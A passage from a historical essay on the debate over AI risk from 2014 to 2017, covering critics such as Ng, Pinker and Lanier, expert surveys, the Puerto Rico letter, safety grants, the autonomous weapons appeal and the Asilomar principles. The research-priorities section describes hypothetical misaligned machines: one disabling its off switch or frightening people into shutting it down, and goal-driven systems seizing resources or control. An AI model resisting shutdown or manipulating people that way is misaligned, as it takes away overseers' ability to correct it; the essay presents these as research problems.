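The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had answered this two months earlier. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but argued that work on safety should begin at once because it would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as climate change does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the same comparison in its reply to the Edge exchange of November 2014, and complained that thousands of able people worked on climate change but only a handful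 on the safety of advanced AI.

The strength of this reply depends on how long human-level AI will take to arrive and how long preparation will take, and neither is known. MIRI cites a survey in which the most cited AI researchers gave, as their median answers, a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. If preparation takes thirty years, work that begins in 2015 will end in 2045, when on those figures the chance that human-level AI already exists is not far below a half. To wait safely, Ng would have to be nearly certain that it was centuries away, and he had just said he didn't know. But the thirty years is also a guess, and MIRI does not explain how it arrived at "several decades".

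Jaron Lanier, whose essay had started the Edge exchange, gave a better reason for doubting forecasts. He wrote that knowing you are accelerating doesn't tell you that you will arrive soon if you don't know what ground lies ahead. He was right, and his argument counts equally against anyone who is sure that advanced AI is far off.

The Mars comparison is also biased toward the side making it. Colonists would see overcrowding coming for decades and could build more houses or have fewer children, whereas a machine with slightly wrong goals may work well until it is too powerful to correct. Baidu and its competitors were also paying a great deal for more capable AI in 2015, while nobody was funding work to overpopulate Mars.

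Ng's strongest objection concerned what anyone could usefully do. Russell himself had told GiveWell that the subject lacked a technical framework. Russell concluded that researchers should develop one, while Ng concluded that his own time was better spent on other things. These positions are closer than they sound. At a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, according to Fortune (2016), Ng said he did not object to people starting committees to study the question, "but I don't want to be on it". He still thought the danger was far off. The Future of Life Institute reports that at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning, he changed his comparison from worrying about overpopulation on Mars to worrying about it on Alpha Centauri.

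### Intelligence without ambition

Ng had spoken of software "turning evil", and other critics asked why it ever would. In a comment on Lanier's essay, which MIRI quotes at length, Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, accused the pessimists of reading the psychology of aggressive men into the idea of intelligence. He argued that despots want power because natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate in a certain way. Intelligence, in his view, is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Rodney Brooks, the roboticist, thought people were mistaking real but narrow advances in machine learning for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own, which he considered far harder to build and which nobody knew how to begin building.

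Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, distinguished intelligence from autonomy: a program can be very good at a task without being free to decide what to do next. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a collection of such objections, opens with his complaint that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy".

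MIRI agreed with Pinker that goals are extraneous to intelligence. This is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in other words, and the case for danger starts from it. In MIRI's example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would take over for the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip machine, without any lust for power. MIRI quotes Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

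Pinker therefore refuted the films but did not address the argument about misspecified goals. Brooks's objection has the same weakness, because a goal that a programmer typed in can be as dangerous as an intention. But MIRI overstates its case when it claims that taking over the world is a very good idea for almost any goal. As the factory example showed, the harm depends on how much the machine controls and on whether it pushes its goal as far as it can. MIRI mentions goals that need no maximising in one parenthetical remark and refers the reader to Bostrom's book.

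Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is harder to dismiss. A system can be intelligent without being autonomous, and the pi argument applies much less to one that only answers questions and waits for a person to act on each answer. Whether that is reassuring depends on what people choose to build. Waiting for approval is slow, so customers may well ask for autonomy too, and a company that lets its program place orders or send messages by itself will often beat one that doesn't.

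Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote in the same exchange that, so far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. MIRI replied with the example of Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm whose automated system lost more than $400 million in under an hour in August 2012, nearly bankrupting the firm faster than anyone could react. A botched software update caused the loss, and the program was not remotely intelligent, so the case supports Wiener's warning about speed but is weak evidence about Bostrom's superintelligence.

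The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments, then and later. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only about one in five had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to seek resources. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

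### Lanier and the myth of AI

Lanier himself objected to the idea of AI, not to the programs. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition, and he called that work wonderfully useful. He disliked the story that such programs are leading to a new kind of being, superior to us and perhaps dangerous, which he considered a religion expressed in technical terms, with its own end of days. He thought the biggest threat from AI came from the fact that it does not exist.

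Lanier's main example was automatic translation. Researchers tried for decades to write a compact set of rules for turning one language into another, and failed. They succeeded by collecting enormous numbers of passages that people had already translated and matching new sentences against them phrase by phrase. Because slang and news change, companies that offer automatic translation need new examples every day, and they take them from millions of translators without asking or paying. The translators' incomes fall, although the programs cannot work without them. Lanier argued that a company hides these people's contribution when it presents the result as the achievement of an artificial mind. He compared this to telling labourers that their pyramid is for a god when it is for the ruling class.

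He also argued that the myth makes people too trusting. People who believe that a clever machine chose a film or a date for them tend to accept the choice. But the system learns from people it has already influenced, so nobody can tell how much its choices reflect their taste and how much they shape it. Finding out would require a group of people the system had never influenced.

Lanier then used a thought experiment to address the fear that AI could end the world. Suppose anybody could cheaply print a small drone that flies off and kills someone. He saw no important difference between teenagers or terrorists sending out swarms of these drones and a self-directed program doing so. He argued that the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that society has to stop such drones from spreading whoever or whatever is behind them. In his view, talk of rebellious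 algorithms lets people in the technology business avoid that awkward political job.

MIRI replied in a footnote that calling the actuator the important part is like saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not because of their intelligence. Lanier is mostly right about the drones, since limiting their sale would help in both cases, but in his example the weapon is known in advance. A machine that was much better than people at planning could choose a means that nobody had thought to restrict, or could pay people to act for it. Lanier also said that no algorithm was yet good enough to run the drones, which was also Ng's objection.

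MIRI did not answer Lanier's argument about translators and did not need to, because a company can underpay the people whose work its program depends on and also lose control of the program. But Lanier's economic complaint was about something that was happening in 2014, and it has held up better than his claim that the danger from autonomous programs is a fantasy.

Another contributor, the physicist Lee Smolin, complained that the pessimists seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom argued that way, and that progress had been fast in some parts of AI and slow in others. MIRI was right about itself and Bostrom, but Smolin's complaint did apply to Price and Tallinn, who had relied heavily on growing computer power in 2012.

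### The Luddite Award

Lanier also blamed the myth for the inflated promises that had led to the AI winters. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, feared that too much alarm would lead to another AI winter.

ITIF gives a yearly Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines, for what it considers the worst anti-technology ideas. It announced ten nominees for 2015 on 21 December and let the public vote for a month. On 19 January 2016, ITIF (2016) gave the award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had spread alarm about AI and had received 27 per cent of the vote. ITIF did not say how many people voted.

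ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that science-fiction doom scenarios frighten the public and politicians, eroding support for researching and using AI, which he thought growth in productivity and wages depended on. He didn't call Musk or Hawking Luddites personally, and he said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in AI research, including safety research. But he said a remark about summoning the demon "takes us two steps back". ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a critical blog post that argues that not all innovation is good, recalls that the main award for the previous year, 2014, had gone to American states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to the public. Two of the ten nominations for 2015 covered Hawking, because ITIF (2015) also listed the supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons.

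The mockery includes a serious argument. If AI will prevent road deaths and medical errors, more people die with every year of delay, and someone who causes a delay by exaggerating a remote danger has done real harm. Etzioni made a similar complaint in 2016, that predictions of doom often leave out the benefits. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They compared the complaint to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity, and pointed out that Bostrom, in his book, expects wonderful things if people solve the problem of control.

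Their comparison refutes the charge of forgetfulness, but Atkinson's point was about the warnings' effect on investors and politicians, and his announcement offers no evidence of that effect. The collapses in funding that Lanier describes followed broken promises, not warnings, and investment in AI kept growing after 2015. It might have grown faster without Musk's remark about a demon, but nobody can check that. Russell, by contrast, expected AI to lose public support, as nuclear power had, if its researchers ignored the dangers.

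The complaint that distant fears distract from present harms was still mild in 2016. Ng told the San Francisco conference that killer robots did not concern him, but that he did foresee robots taking people's jobs. A year earlier he had said that machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation displaced farm labourers. The complaint assumes that politicians and newspapers have limited attention, and that stories about extinction take more than their share. One could reply that the four scientists of 2014 had raised jobs and weapons in the same article as superintelligence, and that the few dozen people studying extinction were not taking many researchers away from labour economics. But in 2016 both sides were guessing about the effect on newspaper coverage, and researchers ran experiments on the question only years later.

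### Two surveys, two headlines

Both camps also claimed that experts agreed with them. Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI researchers. They received 170 replies to 549 invitations, or 31 per cent. In 2016 Etzioni put a single question to the fellows of AAAI, researchers whom the society has honoured for their work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. The most cited researchers and the fellows are similar groups, so they make the best comparison.

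| | Müller and Bostrom, most cited researchers | Etzioni, AAAI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 29 of 100 | 80 (41%) |
| Question about time | By what year do you see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human? | When will we achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it? |
| Answers | Medians: 2024, 2050 and 2070 | Next 10 years: 0%; 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
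| Question about harm | How likely is each of five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)"? | None |
| Answers | More than half gave the two bad outcomes at least 15% between them | None |

Etzioni published his results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reached that conclusion by adding the 67.5 per cent to the 25 per cent, which makes 92.5 per cent who did not expect superintelligence within 25 years, and by calling anything further off "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

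Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats. Their answers about timing are also consistent with the earlier survey, in which the typical highly cited researcher gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, with superintelligence presumably some time after that. Etzioni's 25-year period ended in 2041, so someone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" and counted towards a headline about experts who see no threat. This happened to Russell, who was annoyed to find himself among the unworried. He and Dafoe asked whether we should also ignore climate change because the worst of it is more than 25 years away.

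Dafoe and Russell also oversold their side a little. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the top 100 researchers, without saying that only 29 replied, so "more than half" could mean fifteen people. Those 29 gave existential catastrophe an average chance of 8 per cent, against 18 per cent across all four groups surveyed, which included enthusiasts for artificial general intelligence. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That reads a lot into the answer "more than 25 years", when the only later option was "never". A quarter of the fellows chose "never", a striking minority view that Dafoe and Russell did not discuss.

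Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, maintained that his data were unique, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years".

### What researchers have said since

Much larger surveys followed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group, has run one four times, each time contacting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, covers the latest round. Grace's team asked the questions in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The milestone is high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's.

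| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 figure as 2059, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2060. With either figure, the predicted date hardly changed for six years, then moved more than a decade earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. In 2016 the typical researcher thought the machines were 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 only 18. Ng's timescale of hundreds or thousands of years now looks like an outlier among his colleagues' views, though the machines have not arrived and his colleagues may be wrong.

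There is good reason not to rely on the exact years. Grace's team also asked the same population when machines could take over every occupation, and the median answer in 2024 was 2098, 56 years later than the median answer for every task. It is hard to see how machines could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people for half a century before they could do all jobs. Portfolio reports that Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large. At least one of the two answers must be very wrong, and perhaps many respondents have no settled opinion.

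Other recent polls vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, and its panel includes economists and policy researchers. In October 2026 the trade publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent of them thought AGI already existed, while just over half said it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that researchers no longer agree on what counts as AGI.

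Opinion on Good's intelligence explosion has also moved a long way from the AAAI panel's scepticism. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in the late summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies did. The sample was small and chosen by the interviewers, so it cannot measure opinion in the field, but the idea is no longer a fringe one.

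The figure that newspapers quote most is the probability survey respondents give that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which borrowed the question, reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for 2023. In 2024 the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very high probabilities.

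The mean, which rose by about two points, is a better guide to how much opinion changed than the median, which doubled in a year. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a small number of answers can move the median a lot. Of the 1,489 answers to the three versions of the question in 2024, 51 per cent were 10 per cent or more. If thirty people had said 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10.

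The question also combines human extinction with an outcome in which machines push people permanently out of power but don't kill them. Both are existential risks as Bostrom defines them, but the researchers did not say there was a one in ten chance of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports on critics who think the framing makes the danger look larger and say that preoccupation with it draws attention from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

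Others suspect that worried people are more likely to reply to the survey. Grace responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit at the mention of extinction. At most about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about those effects also gave a median of 5 per cent.

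This rebuts the charge that activists produced the survey's result, but it also means that many of the answers behind the famous number came from people who could barely remember having considered the question. Grace calls the answers rough estimates. She defends them on the narrower ground that the surveys disprove a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

Grace's argument about who replies is persuasive but not conclusive. About 760 people gave 10 per cent or more in 2024, equal to about 4 per cent of the 19,874 addresses her team wrote to. Nobody knows what the majority who did not reply think. A Harvard study that borrowed her question shows how much self-selection can distort the results. Its audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, and their median answer before the event began was between 40 and 60 per cent. Nothing suggests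 a distortion on that scale among Grace's respondents. Her sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

Surveys of AI researchers can still support opposite headlines. O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk. AI Impacts objects that just 4 per cent of those invited took part. Even with perfect samples, this result and Grace's could both be true, since a person may put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still worry more from day to day about faked videos. In Grace's survey, 83 per cent found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said this of powerful AI with badly set goals. The word "catastrophic" can also mislead. In *Prioritization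 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changes. A financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as catastrophic in that study, so an outcome can meet the definition without threatening humanity's survival.

The most useful question in Grace's survey for judging the claim of neglect is whether society should give more priority to research on AI safety. About half of the researchers thought so in 2016, and 72 per cent did in 2024. They agree much less about what else to do. When asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most hopeful, 34 per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower, and 29 per cent the current pace.

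## 2015 to 2017: open letters, research money and the weapons appeal

From 2 to 5 January 2015, Russell joined about seventy people at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a meeting hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and three others had founded the previous spring. Less than a year before the meeting, Russell had proposed shutting a dozen researchers away to work out a technical framework. By July the subject had a list of research problems, an open letter in support of it and 37 funded projects.

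### A conference without reporters

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, on the organising committee. The committee also included Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Among those who attended were Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge, Musk, Ilya Sutskever, several economists and Google's chief lawyer. A few years earlier, hardly any leading AI researchers had discussed superintelligence in public, but some were now organising discussions of it.

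The programme separated two questions that people usually argue about together. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. In the afternoon Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk discussed whether such machines would have goals, and what they would then do, in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?".

The institute kept the press out so that people would speak candidly, and nobody could repeat another person's remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that the organisers had planned the meeting for at least six months without telling journalists, and at first would not release a full list of attendees. The secrecy was understandable after the Terminator pictures of 2012, but it means that outsiders cannot tell how far the sceptics and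 the worried moved towards each other that weekend, beyond what the documents show. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, describes the result as a set of research priorities on technical, legal and economic problems. The participants issued no joint estimate of when human-level AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be.

### "Pitfalls"

The letter came out on Sunday 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 signatories by then, and the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists a later total of 11,251.

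The letter has four paragraphs. The first describes progress in speech recognition, translation and other tasks. The second says that small improvements have become worth large sums, which attracts more investment, and that the benefits could include an end to disease and poverty. The third recommends more research to ensure that AI systems are robust and beneficial, adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The last calls such research important and timely. The only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The words "extinction", "superintelligence", "risk" and "safety" do not appear.

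One sentence in the letter, about civilisation being a product of human intelligence, comes almost unchanged from the article that Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had published the previous spring. The letter omits the warning that followed it in the article, that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. Tegmark wanted wording that people on both sides could sign, and the signatories included both Yudkowsky and Etzioni, as well as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers on neural networks.

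The list of names is good evidence that leading researchers wanted work on making AI do what people intend, but very poor evidence of how many thought AI could end humanity. Etzioni also called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker. In March 2015 Bengio complained in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* that claims of extreme danger might turn investors and students away, and that someone who believed them might attack AI researchers.

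Newspapers and websites reported on the letter without making the distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, for the technology site CNET, Statt (2015) wrote that experts were working to stave off the worst "when -- not if" machines became smarter than people, a prediction the signatories had not made. Gizmodo titled its article *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*. BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is fairly accurate, but its headline is nearly the opposite of the truth, since the signatories had asked for more research and pledged nothing. The BBC article also included Hawking's remark from December about the end of the human race.

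Popular Science accused such journalists of lying. Selman told its reporter that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria and that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He wanted "a few people" to study whether a runaway improvement in AI was even possible. He doubted it because, as computer scientists know well, each extra variable doubles the work in many problems. A machine a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more variables, so a system that keeps acquiring better hardware may gain very little ability. This is a more definite objection to Good's conjecture than anything in the AAAI panel's report, but it applies only to problems of that kind, and a cleverer method can sometimes avoid the doubling.

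Within days the magazine had to add a correction, because Musk had given the institute $10 million and spoken of outcomes that civilisation might not recover from. The journalists had misreported the text, but they were right about what worried several of the people behind it.

### The list of problems

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the document attached to the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) begin with economics and law. They ask which jobs machines will take over first, and whether measures such as GDP will still mean much in a heavily automated economy. They note that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on American roads, the makers might face 20,000 lawsuits and receive no thanks. They then divide the technical work into four areas, each with short-term and long-term problems.

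| Area | Question | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that a car's software meets its specification | Do the same for a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Write a specification without loopholes | Get a machine to learn what people value |
| Security | Can an outsider manipulate it? | Keep intruders out | Contain a system that may itself be the attacker |
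| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Hand the wheel back to a driver in time | Build a system that does not resist being switched off |

The difference between the first two areas is the most useful idea in the document. An engineer who verifies a system proves a statement of the form "if the surroundings satisfy assumptions φ, the behaviour will satisfy requirements ψ". The system can still do harm if the assumptions are false, as when a car with brakes proven for dry roads meets ice, or if the requirements are wrong. Russell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the floor holds 10 grams of dirt, a robot that works as intended collects 10 grams and stops. A robot that tips out its container and starts again twenty times collects more than 200 grams, which satisfies the instruction far better.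 No proof can detect this problem, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to compare the requirement with.

The long-term problems are stranger. In one, a machine will build an improved successor only after proving that the successor reasons soundly. If the successor uses the same logical rules, the machine would in effect have to prove that its own rules are sound. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Russell and colleagues do not know whether anyone can overcome this obstacle.

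Switching a machine off raises a similar problem. A machine that expects 100 points for finishing its task, and none if somebody stops it, has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers offer 150 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself or frighten people into pressing it. If they offer exactly 100, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. The document calls a system that accepts shutdown and correction "corrigible" and lists how to design one as an open problem.

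Russell and colleagues raise extinction only indirectly. Near the end, they quote Horvitz asking whether superintelligences could threaten humanity, alongside the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. They argue that few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, and then, much as Rees had done, compare modest spending on the problem to home insurance. Smoke alarms would be a better comparison, since insurance pays for a new house but doesn't prevent the fire. They also "vigorously contest" the charge that their concerns are anti-AI. Their list of research supports them, because engineers would want most of the short-term work done even if superintelligence were impossible.

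### Following the money

Musk announced his gift on 15 January, four days after the letter appeared. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). CSER (2015) expected most of the money to go to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its report *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

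Almost 300 teams applied, and on 1 July Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 winners in *And the winners are…*. They shared about $7.2 million over up to three years. Musk's gift supplied $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that had grown out of GiveWell, added $1,186,000. The largest share, about $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for policy research, and the other 36 teams received an average of about $158,000 each. Three projects, at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere, aimed to have machines learn human preferences by watching behaviour. Others covered explanations that people can follow, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons, which received $136,000 according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reports a grant of $49,310, enough for one part-time researcher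 until September 2016. Her first survey of AI researchers took place in 2016, so this may have been the best value of the grants.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) is unusually frank about the weaknesses of the process. The organisers told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. This may partly explain why deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was under-represented among the winners. That was a serious gap, because deep learning is the method behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that its staff had friends and former colleagues among the applicants, and that two of GiveWell's analysts shared a house with the director of MIRI, which had submitted two proposals. Informed judges with no such ties would have been hard to find in so small a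 field, but the ties give outsiders reason to examine the choices closely.

In December, the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* announced £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. This was about twice the value of the 37 grants together. Three years earlier, the Cambridge founders had been looking for seed money. The centre would have Price as director and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It was to take up the concerns about high-level AI and place them "in a broader context", including responsible development and autonomous weapons.

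Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI research this work represented, but a rough upper limit is possible. The 37 grants came to about $2.4 million a year. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, wrote that major corporations had invested billions of dollars in AI and robotics in 2014. Even if that means only $2 billion, the grants were worth about one dollar for every 800 invested. The comparison is loose, since corporate investment includes much besides research, and engineers do safety work under other names. Still, the grants would have exceeded 1 per cent of AI research spending only if the whole world spent less than $240 million a year. Vicarious alone had received $40 million from Musk and his fellow investors.

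Some people in the programme were later very influential, though it is difficult to credit particular results to particular grants. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, led one of the projects on learning human values. In 2017 he published a training method with several others, including Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy review the proposals. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A program uses these choices to predict what the person will prefer, and the robot practises the behaviour that the program rates highly. With about 900 comparisons the robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody had managed to define in a formula. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants, including ChatGPT. The method went some way towards solving the problem of validity for chatbots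 and also made them very good products.

### The appeal against autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released a second letter. Its signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who match a description and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans choose the targets for those weapons. According to an article in The Conversation, the first signatories included more than 1,000 researchers, alongside Musk, Hawking, Tallinn, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

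The technology is dual-use, because a drone that can recognise a customer's doorstep and fly round a washing line needs much of the same software as one that hunts a person. The signatories feared weapons that did what their owners wanted, so their concern did not depend on anybody losing control.

The signatories argued that such weapons would be feasible within years, and that if one major power developed them, an arms race was almost inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no scarce materials, so factories could make them cheaply until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and would suit anyone who wanted to assassinate an opponent or kill the members of one ethnic group. The signatories granted that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties, but thought it would also lower "the threshold for going to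 battle" (quoted in WGBH, 2015).

The argument for a treaty depends on the arms race. Two rival powers may both prefer a world without these weapons, but each may think the worst outcome is to be the only one without them. Each then builds them, whatever the other does. A ban can change this only if each side can see that the other is complying.

The signatories of the weapons appeal compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no wish to make weapons and have supported the treaties against them. The comparison is only partly encouraging. No army openly equips itself with anthrax, and a state that uses nerve gas is widely condemned. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which provided for no inspections, and ran a huge secret programme for years afterwards. Most biologists' reluctance to make weapons did little to prevent this, because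 the government hired enough who were willing.

Verification would be even harder for AI weapons. Inspectors can look for stocks of nerve gas, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight, and another could change it back before the inspectors arrived. Evan Ackerman, a writer for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, objected that no ban could stop people from assembling such weapons out of cheap commercial parts. He preferred to make armed robots behave ethically. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had long argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. The weapons are also hard to define, because some naval guns already select and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, and whether a weapon is "offensive" depends as much on how someone uses it as on the weapon itself.

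Ackerman was right that a ban would not stop a determined group with a workshop. The signatories were more concerned with mass production, which takes an industry and is much easier to notice. A treaty could stop arms companies from selling such weapons even if some people still built their own. Governments would also have to agree on a definition. Russell and Tegmark's own research document had listed definition and enforcement as open questions six months earlier, and diplomats had been debating both in Geneva since 2014.

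Reporters tended to conflate the weapons appeal with the warnings about extinction. WGBH presented it as a more forceful version of the concerns in January's letter, although weapons had been only one of many topics in the document attached to that letter. The Conversation followed the list of signatories with a reminder that Musk, Hawking and Wozniak had warned about the danger of AI to mankind. eTeknix, a computer hardware site, reported that over 1,000 experts were begging the military to hold back, and gave the title and text of the January letter as proof. The two letters were easy to confuse because they shared a host and some signatories. The confusion hurt the weapons appeal, because a diplomat who thought superintelligence was science fiction could now dismiss cheap armed drones as well.

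### The Asilomar principles

Two years after Puerto Rico, the institute brought more than 100 people to Asilomar in California, where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AAAI panel in 2009. CSER (2017) calls the meeting a sequel, and Rees, Price and Tallinn all spoke or sat on panels. The participants produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Eventually 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed the principles. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Sutskever and Amodei.

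One principle states that people should plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", with efforts in proportion to their expected impact. This is the argument from expected loss. Leading researchers had now signed a text containing the word "existential", which the first letter, in 2015, had avoided. The principle gives no probability, so a signatory who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a billion can accept it and do nothing.

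The principle on capability is similarly careful, advising against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus. It discourages claims that AI will never reach a given capability, but gives no date by which it might. Another principle requires strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves, without specifying the measures or who would impose them.

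Two principles concern races. The first is that states should avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. The second is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and signatories have found it the hardest to honour. Hassabis now runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei left OpenAI to found its competitor Anthropic. Kevin Roose, a technology reporter, notes that both signed a statement in May 2023 ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while their companies were competing to build more powerful systems. Musk signed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and founded his own AI company the same year.

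Selman's view also changed. In 2015 he told a reporter that superintelligence was not much of a worry. In The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), he called the new systems very powerful and said that "we cannot understand their impact".

### OpenAI, and whether the warnings backfired

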